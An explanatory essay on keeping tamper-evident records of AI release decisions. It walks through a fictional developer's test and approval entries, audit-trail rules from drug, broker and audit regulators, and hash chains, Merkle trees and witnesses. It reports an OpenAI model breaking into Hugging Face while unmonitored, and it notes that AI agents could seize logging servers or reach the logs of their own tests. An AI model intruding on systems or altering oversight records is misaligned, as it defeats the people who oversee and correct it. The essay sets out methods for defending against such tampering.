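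The record also has to show that each safeguard was switched on for the specific model. Monitoring was not running on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated the model. An entry listing monitoring among the company's safeguards could have been accurate but still badly misled readers into thinking that monitoring covered this model.

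OpenAI then introduced monitoring that examines every token (the small pieces of text a model processes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. The Next Web reports that OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on its most capable models. Since August 7, OpenAI has also applied it whenever its Astra model uses tools. A record needs about this much detail on which models each safeguard covers, during which activities, and from what date.

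### Objections, conditions, names and dates

An approval should state exactly what it permits. Internal use, a trial with a few customers, a general release and publishing the weights carry different risks, and staff who see only the word "approved" may treat permission for a trial as permission to launch. Each condition needs an owner and a deadline, or people can easily forget it after the launch. The record should also name the events that would reopen the decision.

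Objections belong in the record in the objector's own words, together with the reply. If staff leave them out, a decision that divided the experts looks unanimous. After an accident, the objector couldn't prove they had given a warning, and whoever overruled it couldn't prove there was a sensible reason.

The approver's entry should give the person's name and the position they held on the day of approval, because team names are less reliable. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If a record attributed a risk assessment only to "the preparedness team", a later investigator would have to find out who was in it.

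The time of a decision matters because both evidence and rules change, sometimes within weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing some work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, it announced it was rewriting the framework that defined "Critical". After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that the model did meet the threshold.

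Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it specifies adequate safeguards. Someone judging a mid-August decision about Astra would therefore need to know what evidence OpenAI had that day and which rules it was applying. A reader who knew only the September finding might blame staff for ignoring a result they didn't yet have.

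The record should give separate dates for when the approver decided, when the decision took effect and when staff stopped collecting evidence for it. Anthropic marks the evidence cutoff for each Risk Report with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report may include later information, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that this information is complete.

### Who approves a release

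The approver and objection fields have to match the company's actual procedure. OpenAI's is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach in May, before announcing the rewrite in August. Anthropic's is in version 3.4 of its policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts draft a Risk Report and other staff comment on it |
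| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and Trust approval in some cases |
| Who is told? | A board committee can see the process and review decisions; staff can request a summary | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; at least 200 employees get the unredacted report |
| What is published? | For major releases, the scope and results of testing and the reasons for the decision, redacted or summarised where necessary | A Risk Report every three to six months, with every redaction disclosed |

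OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair. It can also decide without the group's participation; OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". A decision record therefore has to show whether leadership accepted the group's recommendation, rejected it or never consulted the group, because an empty field could mean any of these. The board can reverse leadership's decision, and a reversal needs its own entry.

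OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It doesn't explicitly promise to document dissent among the members, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A lone objection could therefore be lost before the recommendation reaches the chief executive. Anthropic sends the internal feedback on a Risk Report to the people who approve it, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. Criticism is more likely to reach decision-makers this way, provided that nobody leaves it out when summarising the feedback.

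At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The record has to show how much the decision relied on that argument, or a reader can't tell whether the right people approved it.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a company following its procedure needs a separate entry for every release. The policy requires each report to cover certain internal deployments that began since the previous one, explaining how Anthropic made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable given what it has since learned. The explanation will be much more convincing if staff recorded their reasons at the time.

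OpenAI and Anthropic use different procedures for changing their safety policies. OpenAI's advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the leaders who approve releases make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board has to approve them after consulting the Trust. An entry for an amendment should name who proposed it and who approved it, particularly if either had wanted to release a model that the old rule restricted.

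Neither document describes a way to detect later changes to these decision records. OpenAI lists an "uneditable database" among its possible safeguards against misaligned models, but the database is meant to log the actions of AI agents.

### A fictional record in four entries

The following record is an example from Aldmoor, an invented developer about to release a model called Aldmoor 4. The record starts with a test plan, which Aldmoor finalizes before it has any results.

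Entry 1: Test plan. March 2, 2026, 10:15 UTC.

- Model: Aldmoor 4, checkpoint 0226, before training to refuse harmful requests. Hash of the weights attached.
- Policy: Aldmoor Safety Framework, version 2.1, in force since January 12, 2026.
- Threshold: "A model that completes 50% or more of the network-attack test has high cyber capability. Aldmoor will not release it without added safeguards."
- Test: 200 simulated attacks on company networks, from task set 5. One attempt per task, four hours each, with coding tools.
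- Scoring: The measured percentage decides, with no allowance for sampling error.
- Approver: J. Petrie, head of evaluations.

The scoring line prevents a likely argument over results close to the threshold. If the tasks are a random sample of possible attacks, a score near 50% on 200 of them has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Without a rule fixed in advance, someone who wanted to release the model could dismiss a result slightly above the threshold as noise.

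Entry 2: Test result. March 9, 2026, 16:40 UTC.

- Model, policy and threshold: As in entry 1, with the same hash.
- Result: 108 of 200 tasks completed, or 54%.
- Departures from the plan: A server fault interrupted seven tasks, and staff ran them again. Logs of both attempts attached. If all seven counted as failures, the score would still be at least 50.5%.
- Conclusion: The model has reached the threshold.
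- Approver: J. Petrie, head of evaluations.

Staff had an understandable reason for breaking the rule of one attempt per task. They recorded the repeats and calculated the least favourable score, so a reader can see that the repeats did not change the outcome.

Entry 3: Release decision. March 20, 2026, 14:05 UTC.

- Model: Aldmoor 4, release build 0318, made from checkpoint 0226 by training it to refuse harmful requests. Hash of the new weights attached.
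- Policy: Version 2.1.
- Evidence: Entries 1 and 2, and a two-day test in which outside specialists got past the attack filter in 3 of 140 attempts. Evidence collected up to March 19.
- Safeguards: A filter on requests for help with attacks, identity checks for security professionals who need fuller access, and monitoring with human review within an hour. All three cover every customer from launch.
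- Recommendation: The safety committee favours release by four votes to one.
- Objection: M. Dudek, lead cyber tester: "Two days is too short, and nobody has tried the filter in long conversations. I would wait two weeks."
- Reply: L. Navarro: "The monitoring covers long conversations while we finish testing."
- Decision: Release to customers through Aldmoor's own service. This approval does not cover publishing the weights.
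- Conditions: M. Dudek's team tests the filter in long conversations by April 3. If testers get past it in more than 5% of attempts, Aldmoor disables the model's network tools until it has made a new decision.
- Approver: L. Navarro, chief executive. Effective March 24, 2026.

Entry 4: Policy amendment. June 15, 2026, 09:30 UTC.

- Change: Version 2.2 replaces version 2.1. The threshold on the network-attack test rises from 50% to 60%.
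- Reason: Outside experts found the simulated networks easier to attack than real ones. Their report of May 28 attached.
- Objections: None received.
- Effect on earlier decisions: Entry 3 stands, with its safeguards and conditions.
- Proposer: L. Navarro, chief executive.
- Approver: The board of directors. Effective July 1, 2026.

Someone who had only version 2.2 of the policy would compare 54% with 60% and conclude that Aldmoor 4 had never reached the threshold. They would think the March safeguards were voluntary and that the company was free to drop them. A reader with all four entries can see that the safeguards were compulsory, and that the chief executive who approved the release proposed a higher threshold three months later. If that makes the reader suspicious, they can ask for the experts' report.

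M. Dudek's team had until April 3 to test the filter in long conversations, but the record also has no entry giving a result. The team may have run the test without recording it, or nobody may have run it.

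## Controlling changes to internal records: rules from medicine and finance

A decision record like Aldmoor's is of little use if staff can rewrite it unnoticed. Drug makers, stockbrokers and auditors have faced this problem for decades, and their regulators have detailed rules for how a firm may change a stored record. All of the rules allow corrections, because people make honest mistakes, but they differ in how much of the earlier version the firm must keep and who must look at it.

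Following one correction through the rules makes their differences easier to see. On March 9, Aldmoor's model completed 108 of 200 simulated attacks, or 54%, which was above the 50% threshold for extra safeguards in Aldmoor's framework. Suppose that on March 12 an engineer, R. Osei, changes the result to 98 of 200, or 49%, because the scoring script had counted ten failed attacks as successes. The framework then no longer requires the extra safeguards. Osei may well be right, since scoring scripts can have bugs. But if the result is in an ordinary spreadsheet, the new figure replaces the old one, and the chief executive who decides on the release eight days later may never learn that the score was once 54%.

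### Audit trails and signatures under FDA rules

In March 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the conditions under which electronic records and signatures can replace paper ones. These conditions, known as Part 11, apply to records that other FDA rules already require, such as those of a drug trial. Section 11.10(e), the main provision on changes, requires companies to use secure, time-stamped audit trails that the computer generates automatically whenever someone creates, modifies or deletes a record (*§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA review and copy it.

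Other parts of section 11.10 help show who was responsible. The company must limit access to authorised people, check that anyone signing or altering a record has the authority to do so, and adopt written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures.

The FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024), its guidance for clinical trials, gives more detail on the contents of a trail. Each entry must include the date and time, the person who made the change, the old value and the new value. The FDA recommends adding the reason but doesn't require it. An entry for Osei's correction might look like this:

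- Record: Aldmoor 4, network-attack test, tasks completed.
- Old value: 108 of 200 (54%).
- New value: 98 of 200 (49%).
- Changed by: R. Osei, evaluation engineer.
- Time: March 12, 2026, 11:20 UTC.
- Reason: Scoring script counted ten failed attacks as successes. List of tasks attached.

FDA inspectors can request everything they need to reconstruct a clinical trial, including the audit trail, so an inspector with the same powers at Aldmoor would recover both scores and Osei's name. The reason given in the entry makes it much more useful, because the inspector could open the ten tasks and check whether the attacks had really failed. But possibly nobody inside the company would look at the trail, because the FDA says periodic review "may be helpful" and leaves the decision to a risk assessment. Aldmoor's chief executive could then approve the release without anyone mentioning the correction.

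The trail can also miss changes that a person makes before saving an entry. The FDA expects a system to log deliberate actions, such as saving or submitting, and edits to completed fields, but not every keystroke. If Osei entered scores by hand, typed 54, reconsidered and saved 49, the trail's first entry would be 49. An AI developer can prevent this by having the testing software write the score to the record as soon as a run ends.

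Anyone who can change the system clock can backdate an entry, so the FDA guidance also recommends that companies restrict this ability to system administrators and document each change. Moving records to a new system can erase their history, because a company may discard the original once it has a verified copy. The FDA therefore recommends that the copy include the original time stamps and the changes people made. If a copy of Aldmoor's database included only the current values, it would lose the earlier figure of 54%.

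Part 11 also covers signatures. Section 11.50 requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. At a company like OpenAI, where an advisory group recommends and the leadership decides, a signature without a stated meaning could indicate either a recommendation or a decision. Section 11.70 requires companies to link each signature to its record so that nobody can remove, copy or transfer it by ordinary means to falsify a record. J. Petrie, Aldmoor's head of evaluations, approved the result when it was 54%. If the software printed Petrie's name under whatever number the database currently held, Petrie would appear to have approved the later figure of 49%.

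The FDA enforces Part 11 less strictly than the text suggests. In August 2003 it announced that it would interpret the regulation narrowly and use its discretion over whether to enforce several requirements, including the one for computer-generated audit trails. The 2024 guidance keeps that policy. Companies must still comply with the underlying rules that require the records, and the FDA can act against them if they don't. For everything else, the FDA recommends that companies use a documented risk assessment to decide whether they need an audit trail. An AI developer that promised in its safety framework to "follow Part 11" might therefore be promising less than readers assumed. Copying the wording of section 11.10(e) into the framework would be better.

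### The EU's Annex 11 and its revision

Medicine factories in the European Union follow a guide to good manufacturing practice, and its Annex 11 covers computer systems. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is less strict than Part 11 about audit trails. Under it, manufacturers should consider building a trail into a system, based on a risk assessment, and should document the reason whenever staff change or delete relevant data. A manufacturer could therefore decide that a particular system didn't need a trail. Osei's explanation would then be on file, but the annex would not guarantee that the original 54% was too.

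The 2011 text deals better with who sees a change. Under it, manufacturers should review their audit trails regularly. For records that support the release of a batch of medicine, they should also be able to print a copy that shows whether any data has changed since the original entry. A similar mark on Aldmoor's result sheet would prompt the chief executive to ask what the score had been before.

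European inspectors and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectors, want to replace this text with a much stricter one. Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 11*, any system in which users can create, modify or delete data should automatically log all their manual actions. When someone replaces a value, the system should prompt them for the reason and store it with the old and new values. Users should not be able to edit the log. Only an administrator with no part in the production work should be able to switch it off, and doing so should itself be logged. A company that followed the draft could not let Osei both correct scores and administer the database that logs the corrections.

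The draft also calls for a reviewer with no direct part in the work to read the trail, look for repeated activities, errors and omissions, and check the reasons for changes. The review should normally take place before the manufacturer releases the batch, and its results should be available to the Qualified Person, the specialist who certifies batches for release. At Aldmoor, a tester from another team would examine the ten disputed tasks before March 20, and the chief executive would receive the findings with the score.

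Under the draft's rule on signatures, a system should either prevent changes to a signed record or clearly show the record as unsigned after a change. Osei's correction would therefore cancel Petrie's approval, and Petrie would have to look at the new figure before signing again. Inspectors should also be able to get a complete copy of the data and the trail in a form they can search and sort. The FDA is more lenient and accepts static files, such as PDFs, where a searchable format isn't practical.

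The draft's wording may change, so it is not yet a safe basis for claiming compliance. The consultation closed on October 7, 2025, according to slides from Ireland's medicines regulator, HPRA (2026). In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reported from an industry conference that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but had not yet reviewed them in detail. The inspectors' work plan, reproduced in GMP Publishing's *EMA*, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target date for the revision.

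### Write-once storage for brokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a more physical approach. Its Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, preserve their records. For years, firms that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage, which nobody can rewrite or erase. Firms once associated such storage with optical disks, but the SEC accepted combinations of hardware and software in 2003 and software alone in 2019, as long as the system prevents changes for the whole retention period.

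With write-once storage, the record of 54% stays in place and Osei's 49% must be added as a second record. An inspector can read both. The firm must also be able to account for who entered the records and any changes to them.

In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, and firms had to comply with the amended rule by May 3, 2023, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). Under the current eCFR text, a firm can instead keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of all modifications and deletions. The trail must contain whatever the firm needs to re-create the original record. With such a trail, 49% can replace 54% on the screen, but the firm must still be able to produce the result as it stood on March 9.

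The SEC (2022) explained that many firms had been running write-once systems only to satisfy the rule. LPL Financial, a brokerage, complained that its own was expensive to build and maintain. Firms did their daily business in other systems, and the write-once copies were snapshots that were hard to search. Even the SEC's own staff didn't usually request these copies, and did so only when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

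The SEC believes that the two options give the same level of protection, but this depends on how well the firm protects the audit trail. If a firm keeps a write-once copy and a separate business system, an inspector can compare the two, and would see that a score had been changed if one showed 49% and the other 54%. A firm that relies on an audit trail may have only one system. If an administrator can alter both the score and the trail, the inspector may have nothing to compare. An AI developer with few evaluations to store could reasonably keep write-once copies of the results and use an audit trail for everything that changes more often.

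In a 2017 petition, trade associations asked the SEC for a looser rule that would require only "appropriate systems and controls" for keeping records authentic and reliable, as the futures market regulator's rule did. One supporter of the petition argued that the audit-trail option would tie firms to particular technologies. The SEC replied that its version let firms choose the technology but required a specific result, which an examiner could test by asking for the original of a record that someone had modified or deleted. An AI developer's board could run the same test without understanding the software, by choosing ten old evaluation results and asking staff for the first saved version of each.

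The audit-trail option has two limits that matter more for AI developers than for brokers. First, it covers final records, but covers drafts only if another rule requires the firm to keep them. For example, a broker's system updates its list of trades all day, but the trail only has to cover the finished daily record. Aldmoor could exploit a rule like this by calling the March 9 score a draft and the March 20 score the record, so its procedures should define the first complete score as a record.

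The second limit concerns changes that software makes. After a commenter pointed out that an automated process often makes the change, the SEC still required firms to log the time but now requires a person's identity only "if applicable". An AI developer might well have an AI agent rescore a test. An entry with the time but no name would satisfy the SEC's rule, but it wouldn't show whom to question about the change. The developer should also log the agent's model version, its instructions and the person who gave it the task.

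Brokers must be ready to produce any of these records immediately for the SEC and other securities regulators. Someone must also sign an undertaking to provide the records if the firm fails to. Before the 2022 amendments, the signer had to be an outside party with its own access to the system. A firm can now appoint one of its senior executives instead. The older rule would suit an AI developer better, since a senior executive may be the person whose decision is under investigation.

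### Closing an audit file

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its rule on records, *AS 1215*, requires auditors to close their file on each audit by a fixed date. After that, they may not remove anything until the retention period ends, normally after seven years. They can still add material, but the file must show when they added it, who added it and why, according to Open Exam Prep's *3.3 Audit Documentation and Quality Management*, a study guide for accountants.

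Auditors used to have 45 days after releasing a report to assemble their final documentation. The PCAOB has since cut the deadline to 14 days, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Accountants now work with electronic files, so they need less time. The shorter deadline also leaves them less opportunity to alter the papers improperly, as Bramwell noted in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* when the board approved the change.

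If Aldmoor applied the same rule to its evaluation files and counted from the release on March 24, the file on the network-attack test would close on April 7. If Osei found the scoring error on April 20, Osei would have to add a dated and signed note giving the new figure and the reason for the change. The original result would stay in the file, so an inspector would find both.

In the original example, though, Osei makes the correction on March 12, well before the file closes, so a closing date alone would not preserve the 54% score. The standard partly addresses this by also requiring auditors to keep information on significant matters that contradicts their final conclusion. A first score above the threshold would contradict a finding that the model was below it. An AI developer could adopt both rules, but it would still want an automatic trail for the weeks before the file closes, when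 staff make most of their changes.

### How people get around the controls

The simplest way around an audit trail is to switch it off, change the record and switch it back on. Unless the system logs the interruption, a later reviewer would have no reason to suspect a change. The FDA therefore recommends protecting audit trails from being disabled as well as from being modified, and the draft Annex 11 would have the system record any interruption.

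Shared passwords also undermine an audit trail, but less visibly. If five testers use one account called "evals", the trail can be complete and still not show which of them changed a score. The FDA recommends that people work only under their own usernames and that companies keep a dated list of who has access and what each person may do. Under the draft Annex 11, a shared account counts as a data integrity violation unless it is read-only.

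A laboratory can also leave every record untouched and repeat the test until it passes. Suppose Aldmoor's model succeeds on each task with a probability of 54%, independently of the others. A single run of 200 tasks then has about an 11% chance of scoring below 50%. If staff run the test five times, there is about a 45% chance that at least one run scores below that threshold. They could save that run as the official result, and a trail that only records changes to saved results would show nothing wrong.

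The FDA has long dealt with this problem in drug testing. In guidance from December 2018, it told drug manufacturers not to keep testing different samples to get the desired result, a practice known as testing into compliance. It has also cited firms in warning letters for using real samples in supposed trial or preparation runs, which can let a laboratory learn the likely result before the official test. An AI developer could do the same by calling its first run a pilot. To prevent this, the testing software should log the start of every run, whatever staff call it, and a reviewer should compare the number of runs with a plan that the company fixed in advance.

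In 2013 the American subsidiary of the drug maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to federal felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million to settle the criminal and civil cases. The cases were partly about false dates for stability tests, which show how well a drug keeps over time. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA.

Accountants have been caught altering audit papers shortly before inspections. In February 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred an audit partner, Heber Maughan, and fined him $10,000 for altering papers before inspections in 2020 and 2023 and during a related investigation (PCAOB, 2025). He had created, modified and backdated documents after the closing dates and handed them over without disclosing the changes, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions partner for altering workpapers*. The inspections involved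 five audits whose papers he had altered.

The other cases are similar. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions Canadian firm over noncooperation with inspections* reports that the managing partner of Hay & Watson, a Vancouver firm, and his colleagues altered and backdated papers months after the deadline and shortly before an inspection. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes an auditor named Crofoot who altered a file after learning that the PCAOB had selected it for inspection. Crofoot's former firm discovered that some of the audit work had never been done and reported itself.

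In all three cases the rule already forbade the changes, so a written policy was not enough. The timing also suggests that an AI developer should make a locked copy of the relevant records on the day it receives a request from a regulator or an auditor, before the teams involved hear about it. People who know an inspection is coming know which file matters and have a few days to improve it.

Some firms never close their audit files, so a closing date protects records only if someone checks that the files have been closed. In July 2026 the PCAOB sanctioned BDO's Brazilian firm partly for quality-control violations that included failures to archive audit documentation, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Brazilian Audit Firm for Audit Failures and Quality Control Violations* (2026). The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

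These are only the cases that came to light, so they don't show how common such alterations are. The number of cases also depends on how hard the regulator looks. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). It issued its first enforcement order since January on July 21, 2026 (Ho, *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*, 2026). The board changed leaders during this period, which is more likely to explain the drop than a sudden improvement in auditors' conduct.

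### Applying the rules at an AI developer

Most of the technical controls would work at an AI developer with little change. The hardest to adopt may be separating the people who produce results from those who administer the records, because evaluation engineers often build and run their own tools. Aldmoor would have to give control of the audit trail to another group, such as its security or internal audit staff, and remove administrator rights from Osei's team. The company must also keep the logs out of reach of the models it is testing.

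A laboratory uses up part of its sample each time it tests a medicine, but an AI developer can store the model file, the task set and the scoring script and run the same test again years later. An auditor who doubted the 49% could rescore the original logs with a corrected script, which would settle whether the ten attacks had failed. Running the model again would be weaker evidence because its score varies between runs.

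The rules from medicine and finance also depend on other rules that mostly don't exist for AI developers. Part 11 and Rule 17a-4 control changes to records that firms already have a legal duty to keep. California doesn't generally require developers to keep their test logs, so an audit-trail rule copied into its law would cover few records, and a developer could comply without saving the logs at all. For the rule to be useful, the law would first have to list the records that must exist for every evaluation.

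The greatest difference is that the older regimes have inspectors. FDA, SEC and PCAOB staff can demand original records, and a firm that obstructs them faces penalties for that alone. Maughan's violations included breaking the documentation standard and failing to cooperate with inspectors and investigators. California's officials receive summaries of some risk assessments, and the EU's AI Office can request a company's documentation, but neither arrangement includes routine visits to compare a developer's reports with its logs. Without such visits, people outside Aldmoor might not learn of Osei's correction for years, even with a flawless audit trail.

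A developer can make up for part of this by contract. It could give an outside auditor the right to choose files without notice and a read-only account on the record system, much as brokers once had to give an outside party its own access. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, who could do this if their contracts allow it. But the auditors would be reading an audit trail on the company's own computers, so they could miss a rewrite ordered by the company's leaders unless an outside party had held a hash of the trail since March 9.

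## Sealing records with hashes and outside timestamps

An outsider can hold a company to its records without reading them if the company hands over hashes of them before anyone has a reason to alter the records.

### Hashing and chaining the entries

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash.

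Even one extra space changes the hash, so an honest company that exports its records to new software may find that none of the old hashes match. Two people can also confirm the same hash but see different results. If a record had two "result" fields, one with 54% and one with 49%, some programs would read the first and others the last. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions, rejects files with repeated fields before hashing them. A company should do the same, and keep the exact file that it hashed.

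Separate hashes don't protect against deletion, because someone can delete an entry together with its hash. A hash chain addresses this by including the previous hash in each new one. Aldmoor's record has a test plan, a test result, a release decision and a policy amendment. If ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, the chain is:

- h1 = SHA-256(fixed starting value ‖ test plan)
- h2 = SHA-256(h1 ‖ test result)
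- h3 = SHA-256(h2 ‖ release decision)
- h4 = SHA-256(h3 ‖ policy amendment)

Suppose that in July someone with access to the server changes only the 54% in the test result, to 49%. A checker who recomputes h2 gets a different value from the stored one. If the culprit also replaces the stored h2, h3 no longer matches, because Aldmoor computed it from the old h2, and correcting h3 causes the same mismatch at h4.

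Whoever altered the entry therefore has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. A computer can do this for four entries in less than a millisecond, and the new chain passes every check, so a hash chain alone is not enough to detect tampering by a company that controls the whole chain.

### Anchoring the latest hash

Anchoring prevents the company from rewriting the chain undetected. Suppose Aldmoor sends h4, the last hash in its chain, to its auditor on June 15. If someone rewrites the chain in July, h4 will change, and the auditor can detect this by comparing two 64-character strings.

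h4 depends on everything before it, so a mismatch doesn't show which entry changed. If the auditor also received h1, h2 and h3 on the days Aldmoor computed them, h1 will match and h2 won't, so the auditor knows the change is in the test result.

An entry has no outside protection until the company anchors it. If Aldmoor sent a hash only at the end of each quarter, it could alter the March 9 result until March 31, well after the chief executive had relied on it to approve the release. A company should therefore anchor a test result before anyone uses it to make a decision. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a paper on a logging system for AI agents, points out that a company may also delay anchoring on purpose. Someone outside therefore has to notice when an expected hash doesn't arrive.

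The idea dates from 1991, when Haber and Stornetta started with what they called a digital safety-deposit box, a service that keeps a dated copy of every customer's document. Such a service could read its customers' secrets, would need a lot of storage and might lose files. If customers send only hashes, the service can sign each hash with the date and return it without storing anything. But it could still sign a false date.

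Haber and Stornetta proposed two defenses against back-dating. In the first, the timestamping service links each certificate to the one before it and tells each customer who came next. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert a certificate into a sequence that other customers already hold. The only attack left is to invent a chain of fake customers longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. The second defense needs no central service. The document's hash selects a group of users, in effect at random, and each of them signs the date. If half of all users were willing to cheat and a timestamp needed 50 signatures, a forger would have to try about a quadrillion hashes, on average, to find one that selected only cheaters.

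Later in the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* considered an intruder who takes over the computer that keeps the log. In their design, the computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives on Tuesday can't work out Monday's key from Tuesday's, and so can't forge Monday's entries. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key and can check the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999.

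Schneier and Kelsey said that no method can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the logging machine. Their design would help an AI developer against hackers, or against an AI agent that gained control of a server. It wouldn't constrain the developer if the developer ran the trusted machine, because that machine holds the starting key, and anyone with that key can generate all the later ones.

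### Merkle trees and short proofs

Long chains are awkward to check. To confirm that the test result belongs to a chain ending in h4, the auditor also needs the release decision and the policy amendment. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving one entry's place in a chain of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data, whereas their own system did it with three kilobytes.

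They used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The standard formulas come from Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*:

- Leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)
- Node hash = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from combined hashes. Without them, someone could pass off two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry. The standard also fixes how to divide a list whose length isn't a power of two, so everyone builds the same tree.

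Aldmoor's four entries have leaf hashes L1, L2, L3 and L4. L1 and L2 combine to give node A, L3 and L4 combine to give node B, and A and B combine to give the root. Changing 54% to 49% in the second entry changes L2, then A, then the root. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, describes such a change as cascading up through the levels.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove that the test result is there, Aldmoor gives the auditor the result and the hashes L1 and B. The auditor computes L2 from the result, combines it with L1 to get A, and combines A with B to get the root. If this matches the root that Aldmoor anchored, the result is the one in the tree, and the auditor hasn't had to read any other entry.

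The proof grows by one hash each time the number of entries doubles. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a record with a million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later tree begins with the same entries as an earlier one. On March 9 Aldmoor's tree had only two entries, so its root was A. If the auditor kept A, Aldmoor can send the new root and B in June. If A and B combine to give the new root, the June record still begins with the test plan and test result, unchanged since March. If Aldmoor had changed the score, it couldn't find any value of B that combined with the auditor's A to give the new root. For a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

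Crosby and Wallach warn that a record keeper can still alter an entry undetected if they know nobody will ask for proof of it.

### Different logs for different people

Suppose Aldmoor keeps two complete records from the start and shows them to different audiences, which cryptographers call equivocation. The regulator's copy lists the score as 54%, and the investors' copy lists it as 49%. Each copy has its own tree and series of roots, and both pass every test described so far.

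The regulator and the investors can expose it by comparing roots. Two copies of the same log with the same number of entries must have the same root. If one tree is longer, they can ask Aldmoor for a consistency proof, which it can't supply. If Aldmoor signed its roots, the two conflicting signed roots are evidence anyone can verify.

The people who receive roots may not know about each other, so such logs use witnesses. A witness is an independent organisation that receives every new root, checks that it is consistent with the last one, and signs it. The witness doesn't need to see any entries. Checkers then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. Crosby and Wallach also suggest that auditors share roots with each other, or that the keeper publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

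Abak cautions that a dishonest witness can sign two conflicting roots, and that two different signing keys may belong to the same organisation. Requiring several signatures helps. If a root needs signatures from three of five witnesses, Aldmoor could get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least one witness signed both. If it needs four of five, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

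Competitors would make good witnesses to each other's records. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) showed how services that distrust each other can link their histories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each add the others' latest root hashes to their own logs once a day. To rewrite last month's record undetected, a company would then need its rivals to rewrite theirs. Each company would send the others 32 bytes a day, and a fixed schedule would avoid revealing when it was busy with a release.

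### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the best-known public system of this kind, protects websites. When a browser connects to a site, it checks a certificate that a certificate authority issued to confirm who controls the site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack motivated Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues described in 2013.

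Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. Many browsers reject certificates without promises from at least two logs, so an authority that skips the logs sells certificates that don't work in those browsers. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A 2021 revision by the IETF, an internet standards body, keeps both inclusion and consistency proofs.

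The logs have exposed mistakes. On September 14, 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it through the logs. Chrome had begun requiring logging for that type of certificate only that January.

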